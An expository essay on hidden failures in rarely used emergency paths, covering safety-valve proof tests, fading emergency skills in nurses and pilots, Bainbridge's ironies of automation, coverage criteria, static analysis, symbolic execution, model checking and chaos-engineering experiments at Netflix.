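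Before a risky test, staff need to decide what would make them stop it. They also need separate evidence that the shutdown method works, because the emergency shutdown system at Chernobyl had a latent defect.

### Why a passed test may not predict a real demand

The usual formulas for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) assume that a test reproduces the conditions of a real demand. Rausand and Lundteigen call this assumption unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. A valve that closes smoothly in a stopped plant may jam against the full flow from a burst pipe. Ten valves that each pass a test alone may close too slowly together because they share one supply of compressed air. A fire may burn through a cable that was intact during every test.

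Suppose a device has a chance *p* of a hidden failure that tests can find, and a further chance *s* of failing under real conditions even though it would pass a test. Then

PFD = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*

With *p* = 0.006 and *s* = 0.03, the PFD is about 0.036, six times the estimate from the tests. Repeating the same tests more often cannot reduce *s*.

Real trips can provide some of the missing evidence because the equipment has to respond under actual loads and without special preparation. Even a spurious trip is useful if it closes a valve against normal flow. If such a trip happens halfway between two yearly tests and staff confirm that the valve closed fully and on time, it works as an extra test. It halves the valve's average PFD that year, from 0.01 to 0.005, for the failures it would have revealed.

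However, a successful trip does not prove that every part works, because it can hide a dead channel just as a test of the whole system can. A spurious trip that starts in the safety computer does not exercise the sensors. Most real demands are also milder than the worst case the system has to handle, so a valve that has closed 20 times against normal flow may still fail to close when a pipe bursts.

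Managers can also order a trip without warning the staff, so that nobody can oil the valve or recharge a battery beforehand. This gives better evidence of the equipment's everyday condition, but the plant still has to go through a real shutdown and restart. Operators may also believe the emergency is real and take further action that causes harm.

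## How people lose skills in emergency procedures they rarely use

People's emergency skills can deteriorate between uses, just as valves and batteries do. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks that they may never perform for real in their careers. A lost skill is a latent defect because it goes unnoticed until an emergency requires it. For example, a nurse who has forgotten how deep chest compressions should be works normally until a patient's heart stops.

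### How fast skills fade

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill loss, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Each result compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. The review expressed the loss in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes a person from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 16th percentile. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives this breakdown:

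| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

Elsewhere in the dissertation, Tatel summarises the 1998 findings as a loss growing from almost nothing within a day to 1.40 after a year. In the breakdown, however, people seem to have lost more after a week than after two months. One plausible reason is that the rows contain different tasks. Some studies, for example, asked people to memorise nonsense syllables. When Tatel analysed only movement skills in studies from the same era, the loss of accuracy was 0.13 after a week or less and 2.51 after more than a year. The second figure is based on seven results.

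In the 1998 review, people lost more skill on cognitive tasks (1.15), such as solving problems, than on physical ones (0.75). They also lost more on tasks scored for accuracy (1.02) than for speed (0.33), although Tatel warns that accuracy and speed are hard to compare because a person can trade one for the other.

Open-loop tasks, such as keeping aim on a moving target, need continuous adjustment, while closed-loop tasks, such as stripping a rifle, follow a fixed sequence. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on open-loop tasks (1.04 against 0.71), but earlier reviews and a later meta-analysis found the opposite. Arthur and colleagues suspected that their result arose because most of the open-loop tasks in their sample were also cognitive. Tatel found no consistent difference. A fixed order therefore does not guarantee that people will remember an emergency checklist.

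Tatel's analysis covers 457 studies of skills that involve movement. Its journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), reports that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06 for each month without regular use. People had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

Results varied widely around these averages. The length of disuse explained only about 14% of the variation between the accuracy results, and accuracy fell faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world ones. Only 14 of the 493 gaps studied lasted more than a year. The figures may also understate skill loss on the first attempt, which matters most in an emergency, because many studies average several attempts and people relearn quickly. A patient in cardiac arrest, for example, may depend on the first few chest compressions.

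### Resuscitation skills

Some of the best measurements of this skill loss come from hospitals, because many nurses train in resuscitation but seldom perform it. Smith (1999), in *Evaluation of Staff's Retention of BCLS and ACLS Skills*, enrolled 133 nurses at a US Army hospital who had taken a resuscitation course within the previous 10½ months. In the first test, 71% failed basic life support, which includes chest compressions and rescue breaths. Smith then retrained the nurses and randomly assigned them to a final test 3, 6, 9 or 12 months later.

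Three months after retraining, 63% of nurses passed the basic life support test, and after twelve months 58% did. For advanced life support, which adds treatments such as drugs, the pass rates were 30% and 14.3%. Only 103 nurses finished the study, about 13 for each combination of course and interval, so the drop from 30% to 14.3% amounts to about two nurses. The low pass rates at three months are stronger evidence of skill loss than the later decline.

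*Nurses' ACLS, BLS Skills Erode Quickly, Study Confirms* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reports that nurses quickly lost life-support skills but kept their theoretical knowledge. Nurses who could not perform the procedures could therefore have passed a written exam, much as a valve that leaks when closed can pass a partial-stroke test.

*CPR Training for Nurses* followed 112 nurses for two years. Their practical scores in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) fell from about 93% just after training to 83% at ten weeks and 37% at the end. Only 42 nurses took the last test, because the others had moved to different hospitals. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation (2012) reported on a review of 11 studies, which found that advanced skills typically deteriorated within six months to a year. At the time, the standard interval between courses was two years.

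Not every study finds a clear decline. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training* pooled 18 studies of schoolchildren and found that the children kept their skills for at least two to four months. Later results showed declines, but these were not statistically significant.

Regular exposure may slow skill loss. In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses*, knowledge scores differed with time since training among nurses on general wards but not among those in critical care. The study did not track individual nurses' decline, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

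### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Cardiac arrests are rare, so ward nurses get little practice in handling them. Other workers lose practice because a machine has taken over their ordinary work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them.

Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something abnormal happens. Watching gives little practice in controlling the process, so the operator's skill fades. Yet a takeover usually requires more skill than the ordinary work did, because the process is already behaving strangely. An operator who takes over suddenly must also work out the current state of the process while the trouble grows, which they would already know if they had been controlling it by hand.

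More reliable automation makes skill loss worse, because operators take over less often. The first operators of an automated plant may still have skills from the days of manual control, but their successors never had the chance to learn them.

Automation can still reduce the total harm. Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 5% of them. If automation cuts the emergencies to 10 but operators who are out of practice mishandle 20%, mishandled emergencies fall from five to two. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to plan for those two and to expect that less skilled operators will have to handle them.

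### Airline pilots without their usual automation

Pilots lose some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew in a simulator with different amounts of automation, with a copilot who carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

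Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer. As a group, the 16 still flew well by hand. With both systems off during arrival, they missed 1 of 48 course assignments, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed no courses, four speeds and one altitude. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

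Navigation without the flight computer was much worse. None of the pilots had kept up the older method of navigating by radio beacons. All but one could still tune the equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

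Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and made all the airspeed readings false. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed the problem. But 15 followed the false readings until a warning went off because the aircraft was about to stall, meaning that its wings would lose lift. Eight pilots set off the warning four or more times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five increased thrust.

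During the flights, Casner and colleagues asked the 16 pilots about every two minutes whether their thoughts were on the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation does. But with so few pilots, the correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Attentive pilots may also have been better navigators to begin with.

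The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so the loss of skill is an inference. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that supports it, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills held up well, but the pilots had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

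### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The pilots had worked with automation for most of their careers. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill within months. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel, and compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after its introduction.

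Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. This drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The link with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that something else may have changed when the centres adopted AI. A busier schedule, for instance, could lower detection without any loss of skill. All four centres adopted AI, so the study has no unaffected centre for comparison.

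Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may still have known how to find growths but searched less carefully without AI because they were used to it pointing them out. The study ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, and the doctors continued to perform some examinations unaided. Romańczyk suspects that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Fortune (2025). More practice would help doctors who had forgotten how to find growths but might do little to make the others search more carefully. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then testing all of them without it.

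### Which remedies work

One remedy is overlearning, or continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues that found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. The review by Arthur and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit, but 87% of its studies lacked the information needed to measure overlearning.

The evidence for short, frequent refreshers is stronger. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), researchers randomly assigned people to practise on a manikin every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. The sessions lasted a few minutes and included feedback. At the end of the year, the researchers counted how many of the 167 participants could perform two minutes of excellent CPR, with at least 90% of compressions at the right depth and rate and with full release of the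 chest:

| Time between sessions | Share who performed excellent CPR |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

People who practised monthly also practised more in total, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from spacing. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, cites evidence that several short sessions work better than one long one even when the total time is the same. After reviewing 20 studies, Lee generally favours spaced training but urges caution, because the studies differed widely and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

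Frequent practice can be brief. *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance* describes a randomised trial in which students maintained or improved their skills for a year with six minutes of practice a month. Students in the control group became significantly worse at compressing the chest deeply enough between the ninth and twelfth months.

The reasoning about test intervals for valves also applies roughly to people. In Tatel's model, accuracy falls on average by 0.25 standard deviations soon after training and by another 0.08 each further month. If a refresher restored the skill completely, the average loss would be about 0.73 standard deviations with yearly refreshers (0.25 + 0.08 × 6) and 0.29 with monthly ones (0.25 + 0.08 × 0.5). Unlike a valve test, a practice session can restore a lost skill as well as reveal the loss. In Tatel's analysis, occasional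 chances to perform a task, including earlier tests, slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations a month.

Simulators let people practise emergencies without causing them. Casner and colleagues suggest computer-based simulators for navigation and fault diagnosis, the skills their pilots performed worst. However, as Bainbridge recognised, a simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers have thought of. Good performance on a manikin is also only indirect evidence of how someone will treat a patient while frightened relatives are nearby and colleagues are giving conflicting instructions.

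### Why predictable drills mislead

The 747 pilots who said their airlines' regular training included puzzling instrument readings handled the three instrument failures in the experiment no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

An earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) points to the same conclusion. They gave airline pilots emergencies that airlines routinely rehearse, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergency unfolded as it does in training. Their responses were less reliable and varied far more between pilots when it arose in unfamiliar circumstances.

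A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure only has to carry out the response, but in a real flight the pilot must first recognise the emergency. Suppose a pilot recognises an emergency 70% of the time and then responds correctly 95% of the time. A predictable drill will show a success rate of 95%, but the rate in real emergencies is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. The rod test of the Texas City alarm had a similar gap, since it never showed whether liquid would lift the float.

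Trainers can make drills more informative by varying when the emergency occurs and what its first sign is. They can also include sessions in which an alarm is false or nothing goes wrong, so that people have to decide whether to act. Pilots who train with unpredictable and varied scenarios tend to cope better with unexpected situations. Standard scenarios are still useful for teaching the basic response and comparing pilots fairly, but passing one is weak evidence that a pilot can recognize an emergency.

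### Taking over from an AI agent

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, points out that a person who supervises an AI agent is in much the position Bainbridge described. In the database migration, an engineer might approve the restore branch in January and first see it run in November. If the agent stops halfway, the engineer has to work out what it has already done, which data is intact and whether to continue, while customers wait. These are mostly cognitive tasks, like those that gave the pilots trouble. The engineer can look up the restore command in a manual, but not the state in which the agent left the database.

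The studies of nurses and pilots support short, regular practice over an annual course, but they can't supply an exact refresher interval for this work, which involves little physical skill and changes whenever the software does. Once a month, the engineer could restore a snapshot to a spare server without the agent's help while a colleague records how the first attempt goes. The colleague should vary the problem without warning. The row counts might differ one month, and in another they might match even though every phone number is garbled. Sometimes the data should be sound, so that the right decision is to leave it alone.

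Approving the branch also takes current knowledge. An engineer who last restored a database two years ago may find every step of the plan sensible without knowing that the company now takes orders overnight. The company could require at least one approver to have carried out the procedure recently. If it can't keep anyone in practice, it should not rely on an expert to fix a failure within minutes. Keeping the old server as a failover would give someone out of practice time to work out what went wrong.

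## Checking rare program branches before release: coverage, static analysis and symbolic execution

A program's text stays the same until someone edits it, unlike people's skills, which fade between drills. Programmers can therefore look for defects in a rarely used branch before release. The simplest way is to write a test that runs the branch.

### Statement, branch and condition coverage

Coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has executed. Suppose a program runs an error handler when this condition is true:

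(timeout and not retrying) or corrupt

The handler should run if a request has timed out and the program isn't already retrying it, or if the reply arrived corrupt.

Full statement coverage, with every line run at least once, takes only one test here, provided that the test makes the condition true. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires one test in which the condition is true and another in which it is false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each part of the condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this:

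| Test | Timeout | Retrying | Corrupt | Should the handler run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the timeout, tests 1 and 3 only in retrying, and tests 2 and 4 only in corruption. The two tests in each pair have different outcomes. If the programmer forgot to write "and not retrying", tests 1 and 2 would still pass and cover both branches, but test 3 would wrongly start the handler. Test 4 would reveal a missing "or corrupt".

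Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions. Testing every combination takes 2^*n* tests, or eight for three conditions. Some aircraft software contains expressions with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

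Aviation regulators accept the DO-178 standard, which sets coverage requirements according to how much harm a software failure could do. Levels A to C require statement coverage, and levels A and B also require branch coverage. Level A, which covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, also requires MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues describe the 1992 edition, DO-178B. The current edition, DO-178C, keeps these requirements. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the standard is an acceptable way to comply with US airworthiness rules, but not the only one.

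Under DO-178B, developers also have to write their tests from the requirements before measuring coverage. Tests written from the code can't reveal a branch the programmer forgot. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from *n* to *m* and return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A faulty version omits the −1 case. Two ordinary tests run every line and pass. A third test, with *n* greater than *m*, exposes the fault but doesn't raise the coverage score, so someone trying only to raise the score would have no reason to write it.

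Ordinary tests may run an error path only a few times. *Exceptional Behaviors* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) monitored the tests of 25 Python systems and found that 21.4% of the functions the tests ran raised an exception at least once. In the median function of this group, one call in ten raised an exception. For example, the tests called a calendar function 221 times, but only three calls gave it an invalid month. The study does not show how many of the other functions could have raised an exception but never did.

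### What a covered handler can still get wrong

A coverage score shows that a line ran, but not that a test checked the result. Full statement coverage would have exposed the handlers behind 23% of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. Another 35% came from trivial mistakes, for which coverage is less reliable. An empty handler has no lines to cover, and a handler that only writes to a log runs without error. To catch the HBase split failure, a test would have to make the split fail and then try to read the table. With full coverage and result checks like this one, tests might have caught 58% of the failures.

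Coverage would have done little to catch the complex bugs behind a further 34%, such as the HDFS handler that trusted a client with faulty memory. The four tests in the table achieve full MC/DC but never include a corrupt reply that arrives during a retry, so they would miss a handler that then starts a second retry that interferes with the first. Coverage also does not measure how code behaves under load, which was the problem with Amazon's 2001 cache fallback.

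### Searching the code for known mistakes

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it can check a handler that no test reaches. Aspirator, the checker that Yuan and colleagues built, finds the handler for each Java instruction that can raise an exception. It has one rule for each kind of trivial mistake: ignoring an error or only logging it, shutting down after catching too broad a class of exceptions, and leaving a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment in the handler.

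The team estimated that fixing the bugs Aspirator detects would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems it had studied. It then ran Aspirator on nine systems with a total of 36,745 handlers, which took less than 15 seconds per system. Aspirator found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, although most of these projects already used other checkers. One of the bugs was in the recovery code that HDFS uses to restore data by replaying a log of recent changes. The code ignored any exception during the replay, so it could lose the data without reporting an error.

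The team reported 171 of the 500 findings to developers, who fixed or confirmed 143 and rejected 17. One developer wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

Another 115 warnings, or 19% of the total, were false alarms. Most arose because Aspirator doesn't follow calls from one function into another. For example, a programmer may leave a handler empty and then call a function on the next line that checks whether the operation worked. The true rate of false alarms may be higher, because the team counted a finding as a bad practice when it could not tell whether the handler would cause a failure. The team reported 87 such cases to developers, who accepted 58 and rejected 17. If developers rejected a similar share of the rest, nearly 30% of all the warnings would be false alarms.

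That is still a small drawback for a check that takes seconds. More importantly, Aspirator can't detect a handler that looks plausible but does the wrong thing, so it would have missed the HDFS handler that trusted the faulty client.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution can find inputs that a tester would not think of. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of numbers and records what has to be true of them at each branch. Suppose a programmer writes the last step of the database migration like this:

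```
missing = old_rows - new_rows
if missing > 0:
    if free_space < snapshot_size:
        alert the staff
    else:
        restore the snapshot
else:
    switch the website to the new server
```

There are three paths through this code. The requirements for following a path are its path condition. The tool passes each path condition to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy it:

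| Path condition | Input the solver might generate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| old_rows − new_rows > 0 and free_space < snapshot_size | 1 old row, 0 new rows, 0 GB free, 1 GB snapshot | Alert the staff |
| old_rows − new_rows > 0 and free_space ≥ snapshot_size | 1 old row, 0 new rows, 1 GB free, 1 GB snapshot | Restore the snapshot |
| old_rows − new_rows ≤ 0 | 0 old rows, 0 new rows | Switch the website |

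These inputs run every line and take every branch, and all three results look right. However, the approved plan allows the switch only if the row counts match. If the tester adds this requirement, the tool asks the solver for an input that reaches the switch with unequal counts:

old_rows − new_rows ≤ 0 and old_rows ≠ new_rows

One solution is 0 old rows and 1 new row. The programmer thought about missing rows but not duplicated ones, so the program would switch customers to a damaged database. Each decision in this code has only one condition, so even tests with full MC/DC could miss the mistake. If the solver had shown that no solution existed, that would have proved that this code never switches when the counts are unequal.

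Symbolic execution is difficult because the number of paths can double with every branch, a problem called path explosion. A program with 30 independent branches in a row has more than a billion paths, and a loop can add a new path for each extra repetition. Some calculations, such as checksums, are also hard for solvers to handle, and the tool needs a description of how disks and networks behave.

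Yuan and colleagues recommended working backwards from the handler, which avoids exploring every path from the start of the program. To test the HBase handler that shut down the whole cluster, a tester could set a region's status to "opened" directly, without recreating the badly timed server crash. They suggested extending symbolic execution to build such tests automatically, but did not build the tool.

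Working backwards from the handler may produce a test that starts from a state the real program can never enter, so programmers could spend time fixing a failure that would never occur. Reaching the handler once mainly exposes mistakes that appear every time it runs. Finding the complex bugs would require reaching it by many different routes.

### Model checking a recovery design

Model checking can examine a design before anyone writes the code. Engineers model the states each component can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A tool then tries every order of events the model allows and checks whether a stated property always holds.

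For the migration, the property might be that no accepted order disappears. The tool would soon find that an order placed between the snapshot and the restore is lost. If the engineers changed the design to copy orders elsewhere, the tool could show that no sequence in the new model loses one. But if they forgot that the website takes orders at night and left those orders out of the model, the tool would find nothing wrong with the original plan.

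*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes how Amazon's cloud division uses formal models to check its designs. Its engineers first wrote models in TLA+, a language close to mathematics that many programmers found hard to learn. Many teams now use P, which represents a system as components that send each other messages. When Amazon redesigned its S3 storage service so that every read would return the latest write, engineers used P to check the new protocol and removed several design bugs early.

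Code can implement a correct design incorrectly. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, a tool that compares logs from the running system with the behaviour the P model allows. The comparison can reveal mismatches in code that has run, but a recovery path that has not run leaves no logs to compare. Engineers can run such a path in a deterministic simulation, which controls timing and message order. A test can then make a machine fail at a chosen step and repeat the same sequence after a fix.

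AWS has proved properties of the code itself for a few critical components, including part of Firecracker, which isolates customers' virtual machines from the computer that hosts them. Such proofs take a large investment, so AWS reserves them for places where a mistake would be especially serious.

Metastable failures, in which an overload continues after its cause has gone, are difficult for a different reason. Model checkers usually test whether something bad can ever happen and whether something good eventually will, and Brooker and Desai point out that these failures don't fit neatly into either category. AWS increasingly simulates load and delay to study them. DynamoDB's engineers used the modelling language P, but that did not prevent the outage of October 2025, when copies of the program that updated the service's addresses interfered with one another.

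### Error handling in AI-written code

AI coding agents now write much of the code that needs these checks. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 changes that agents had submitted to Java and Python projects. Among those that changed the program itself, only 49.6% also changed any tests. The team then ran the tests of the projects it could build and looked at which of the agents' new lines they missed:

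| Type of new line | Python lines missed | Java lines missed |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a value | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| Raising an exception | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| Inside an error-handling block | 81.0% | 86.0% |

The last Java figure is based on only 43 lines, compared with 1,356 for the Python one. The study did not measure human programmers in the same way, so it can't show that agents test error handling less than people do. It does show that reviewers should not assume that a passing test suite ran the agent's error handling.

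Some AI-written programs have no error handling to test. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), researchers asked three older, small models to write scripts for construction safety. Basic error handling appeared in 3.3% of the scripts from GPT-4o-Mini, 21.3% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% from Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o-Mini's scripts were the most likely to run successfully, so a successful run was a poor sign of robustness. Newer models may do better, and a short script doesn't always need error handling.

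Language models can add missing error checks when tests specify them. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, removed the code that detects and signals errors from 304 Java functions, then gave models the tests the code had to pass and information about the surrounding program. GPT-5 Mini's first attempt passed 95.03% of the time. But someone had already thought of each error and written a test for it, the step programmers missed in the complex bugs. The models also had to signal errors but did not have to write code to recover from them.

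Writing the tests is harder for models. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), researchers gave models a path through a real program and asked for a test that would follow it. This improved coverage, but only 53.7% of the best model's tests passed on the first attempt.

*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn existing tests into checkers that run alongside the program. It produced 334 checkers from 400 tests, and 300 of them gave correct results on other tests. Such a checker could start a contingency path when a program produces wrong data without reporting an error. The checkers slowed the programs by 2.7% to 40.3%, which would be too much for some services.

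### Faults written by language models

Language models can also generate faults for fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause a fault to see how a system responds. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, trained two models on 5,007 real Python bugs and compared the models' faults with those from ProFIPy, a tool that alters code according to rules written by hand. In each of 122 trials, they put one faulty function into a test installation of OpenStack, software for running a cloud service.

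All three methods altered 37 of the same functions. ProFIPy's faults caused a detectable failure in 19 of them, and the two models' faults did so in 18 and 22. The kinds of failure differed more. Twenty of these functions belonged to Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages virtual servers:

| Source of the fault | Service crashed | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| ProFIPy | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
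| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

In a silent failure, OpenStack reported success but left something unusable. For example, one of Qwen's faults made OpenStack report that it had attached a storage disk when the disk didn't work. Chance could explain part of these differences, and De Rosa and colleagues do not conclude that either approach is better in general. Testers have a reason to use both, since they need to check whether the system can restart after a crash and whether anything detects the damage from a silent failure.

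### Why these checks do not carry over to a neural network

A neural network applies much the same series of calculations to every input, so one test can achieve nearly full statement coverage but reveal very little about how the network responds to an emergency. That response depends on numbers set during training, possibly billions of them. No line of code marks the start of an emergency branch, so there is no handler for Aspirator to inspect or for a tester to work backwards from.

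Symbolic execution of a neural network is possible in principle. In a common type of network, each unit passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so it acts like a small "if" statement. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of branches, or about 10^90. Researchers have proved safety properties of a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions. But according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), such proofs become impractical to compute beyond a few thousand units, far fewer than a modern language model has.

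A proof also needs an exact requirement, and a condition such as "the customer data look damaged" is harder to express as a formula than "the row counts differ."

The same problem arises under aviation's rules. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires developers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which nobody can do for an individual number in a trained network. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes European guidance that describes the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic". A language model that chooses its words partly at random may also respond differently to the same input, so a test that passes once may fail the next time.

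Machine learning can still meet the existing rules in some less critical uses. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown this up to level C for selected tasks, such as recognising runway signs. Level C requires statement coverage but not branch coverage or MC/DC.

In the migration, the company can put the row comparison and the restore command in ordinary code and apply all these checks to them. If the agent instead decides whether the data look damaged, even full coverage of the restore script doesn't show whether the agent will run it when it should.

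## Injecting faults and holding drills in live systems

Checks before release examine a program apart from the traffic, settings and other services it will encounter in use. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of failure that these conditions caused at the video service Netflix. In one, an overloaded server responded more and more slowly, and the program calling it held waiting requests in a queue with no size limit, which grew until the program ran out of memory. In the other, a cache stored a temporary error from a service and then returned it to everyone who made the same request.

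Netflix's system was too large to copy in full for testing. Basiri and colleagues argue that even a full copy would not be exact, because simulated customers behave differently from real ones and network settings differ. The services also change independently of one another. Meiklejohn (2022), in *Resilient Microservices without the Chaos*, gives the example of a team that changes its service to return a new kind of error. Another team's program calls that service and has no handler for the new error, even though that program's own code has not changed.

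Some companies therefore inject faults into systems that customers are using, a practice known as chaos engineering. Netflix's best-known tool for this, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a server.

### A Netflix experiment step by step

Netflix's bookmark service remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, the fallback is to start the video from the beginning. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, use this service to explain how their experiments work:

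1. Choose a measure of normal service, which engineers call the steady state. Netflix counts the videos that viewers start each second, a number that follows a predictable daily pattern.
2. State a hypothesis. Here it is that viewers will start about as many videos when the bookmark service fails.
3. Pick 1% of active viewers at random for the experiment and another 1% for comparison. Give each group its own small set of servers, which means two each if the normal system has 180.
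4. Make every call to the bookmark service fail for the experimental group only.
5. Count successful and failed starts in both groups every second, and stop automatically if the fault is harming too many viewers.
6. Remove the fault and compare the groups statistically, including measures such as delay and processor use.

The comparison group is needed because video starts also change for other reasons. A popular new series, for example, would raise them in both groups, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the fault.

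Netflix runs these experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are at work. Concurrent experiments may together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run during a failover between regions.

The experiments revealed several wrongly set time limits and showed that some services mattered more to the business than their owners had thought. In one case, engineers added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. The calling program had a fixed number of threads, each of which could wait for only one answer at a time. For example, a program with ten threads can make 200 calls a second if each call takes 50 milliseconds, but only about 10 a second with the extra delay. All the threads were soon busy, and the program switched to its fallback for a while, even for calls that might have succeeded. The engineers shortened the time limit so that slow calls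 would release their threads sooner.

Passing an experiment means less as the system changes, and Netflix's engineers changed their system hundreds of times a day. The company therefore automated many experiments and repeated them.

### Faults that a small experiment misses

Limiting an experiment to 1% of users protects the other 99%, but it can hide an overload. Testing a single cache at Amazon in 2001 would have hidden one in this way. Suppose a database can handle 600 requests a second and normally receives 300, because a cache answers another 2,700. Disabling the cache for 1% of users raises the database's load to only 327 requests a second, but losing it for everyone raises the load to 3,000.

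Netflix also runs a larger monthly exercise, Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of an entire Amazon region. The company can't switch a region off, so engineers redirect that region's traffic to the others. This tests whether the other regions can take the load, but not whether anyone would recognise a real failure in time.

A fault that affects few customers is also hard to detect in small experimental groups. Suppose the experimental and control groups each start 10,000 videos, and 1 viewer in 200 uses a particular brand of television. If the fault stops videos from starting on all those televisions, the experimental group loses about 50 starts, but chance alone could easily make the two groups differ by 140. Counting errors instead of starts is more sensitive, but one faulty device that keeps retrying can produce a false alarm. Basiri and colleagues (2019) had to raise the error threshold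 for stopping an experiment substantially because of such false alarms.

The type of fault matters too. In one experiment, Netflix made a service return errors, and the rest of the system handled them. A real incident later removed all of that service's servers from the internal directory that other programs use to find them. The experiment had not covered this failure because the tool it used could inject only one type of error at each point.

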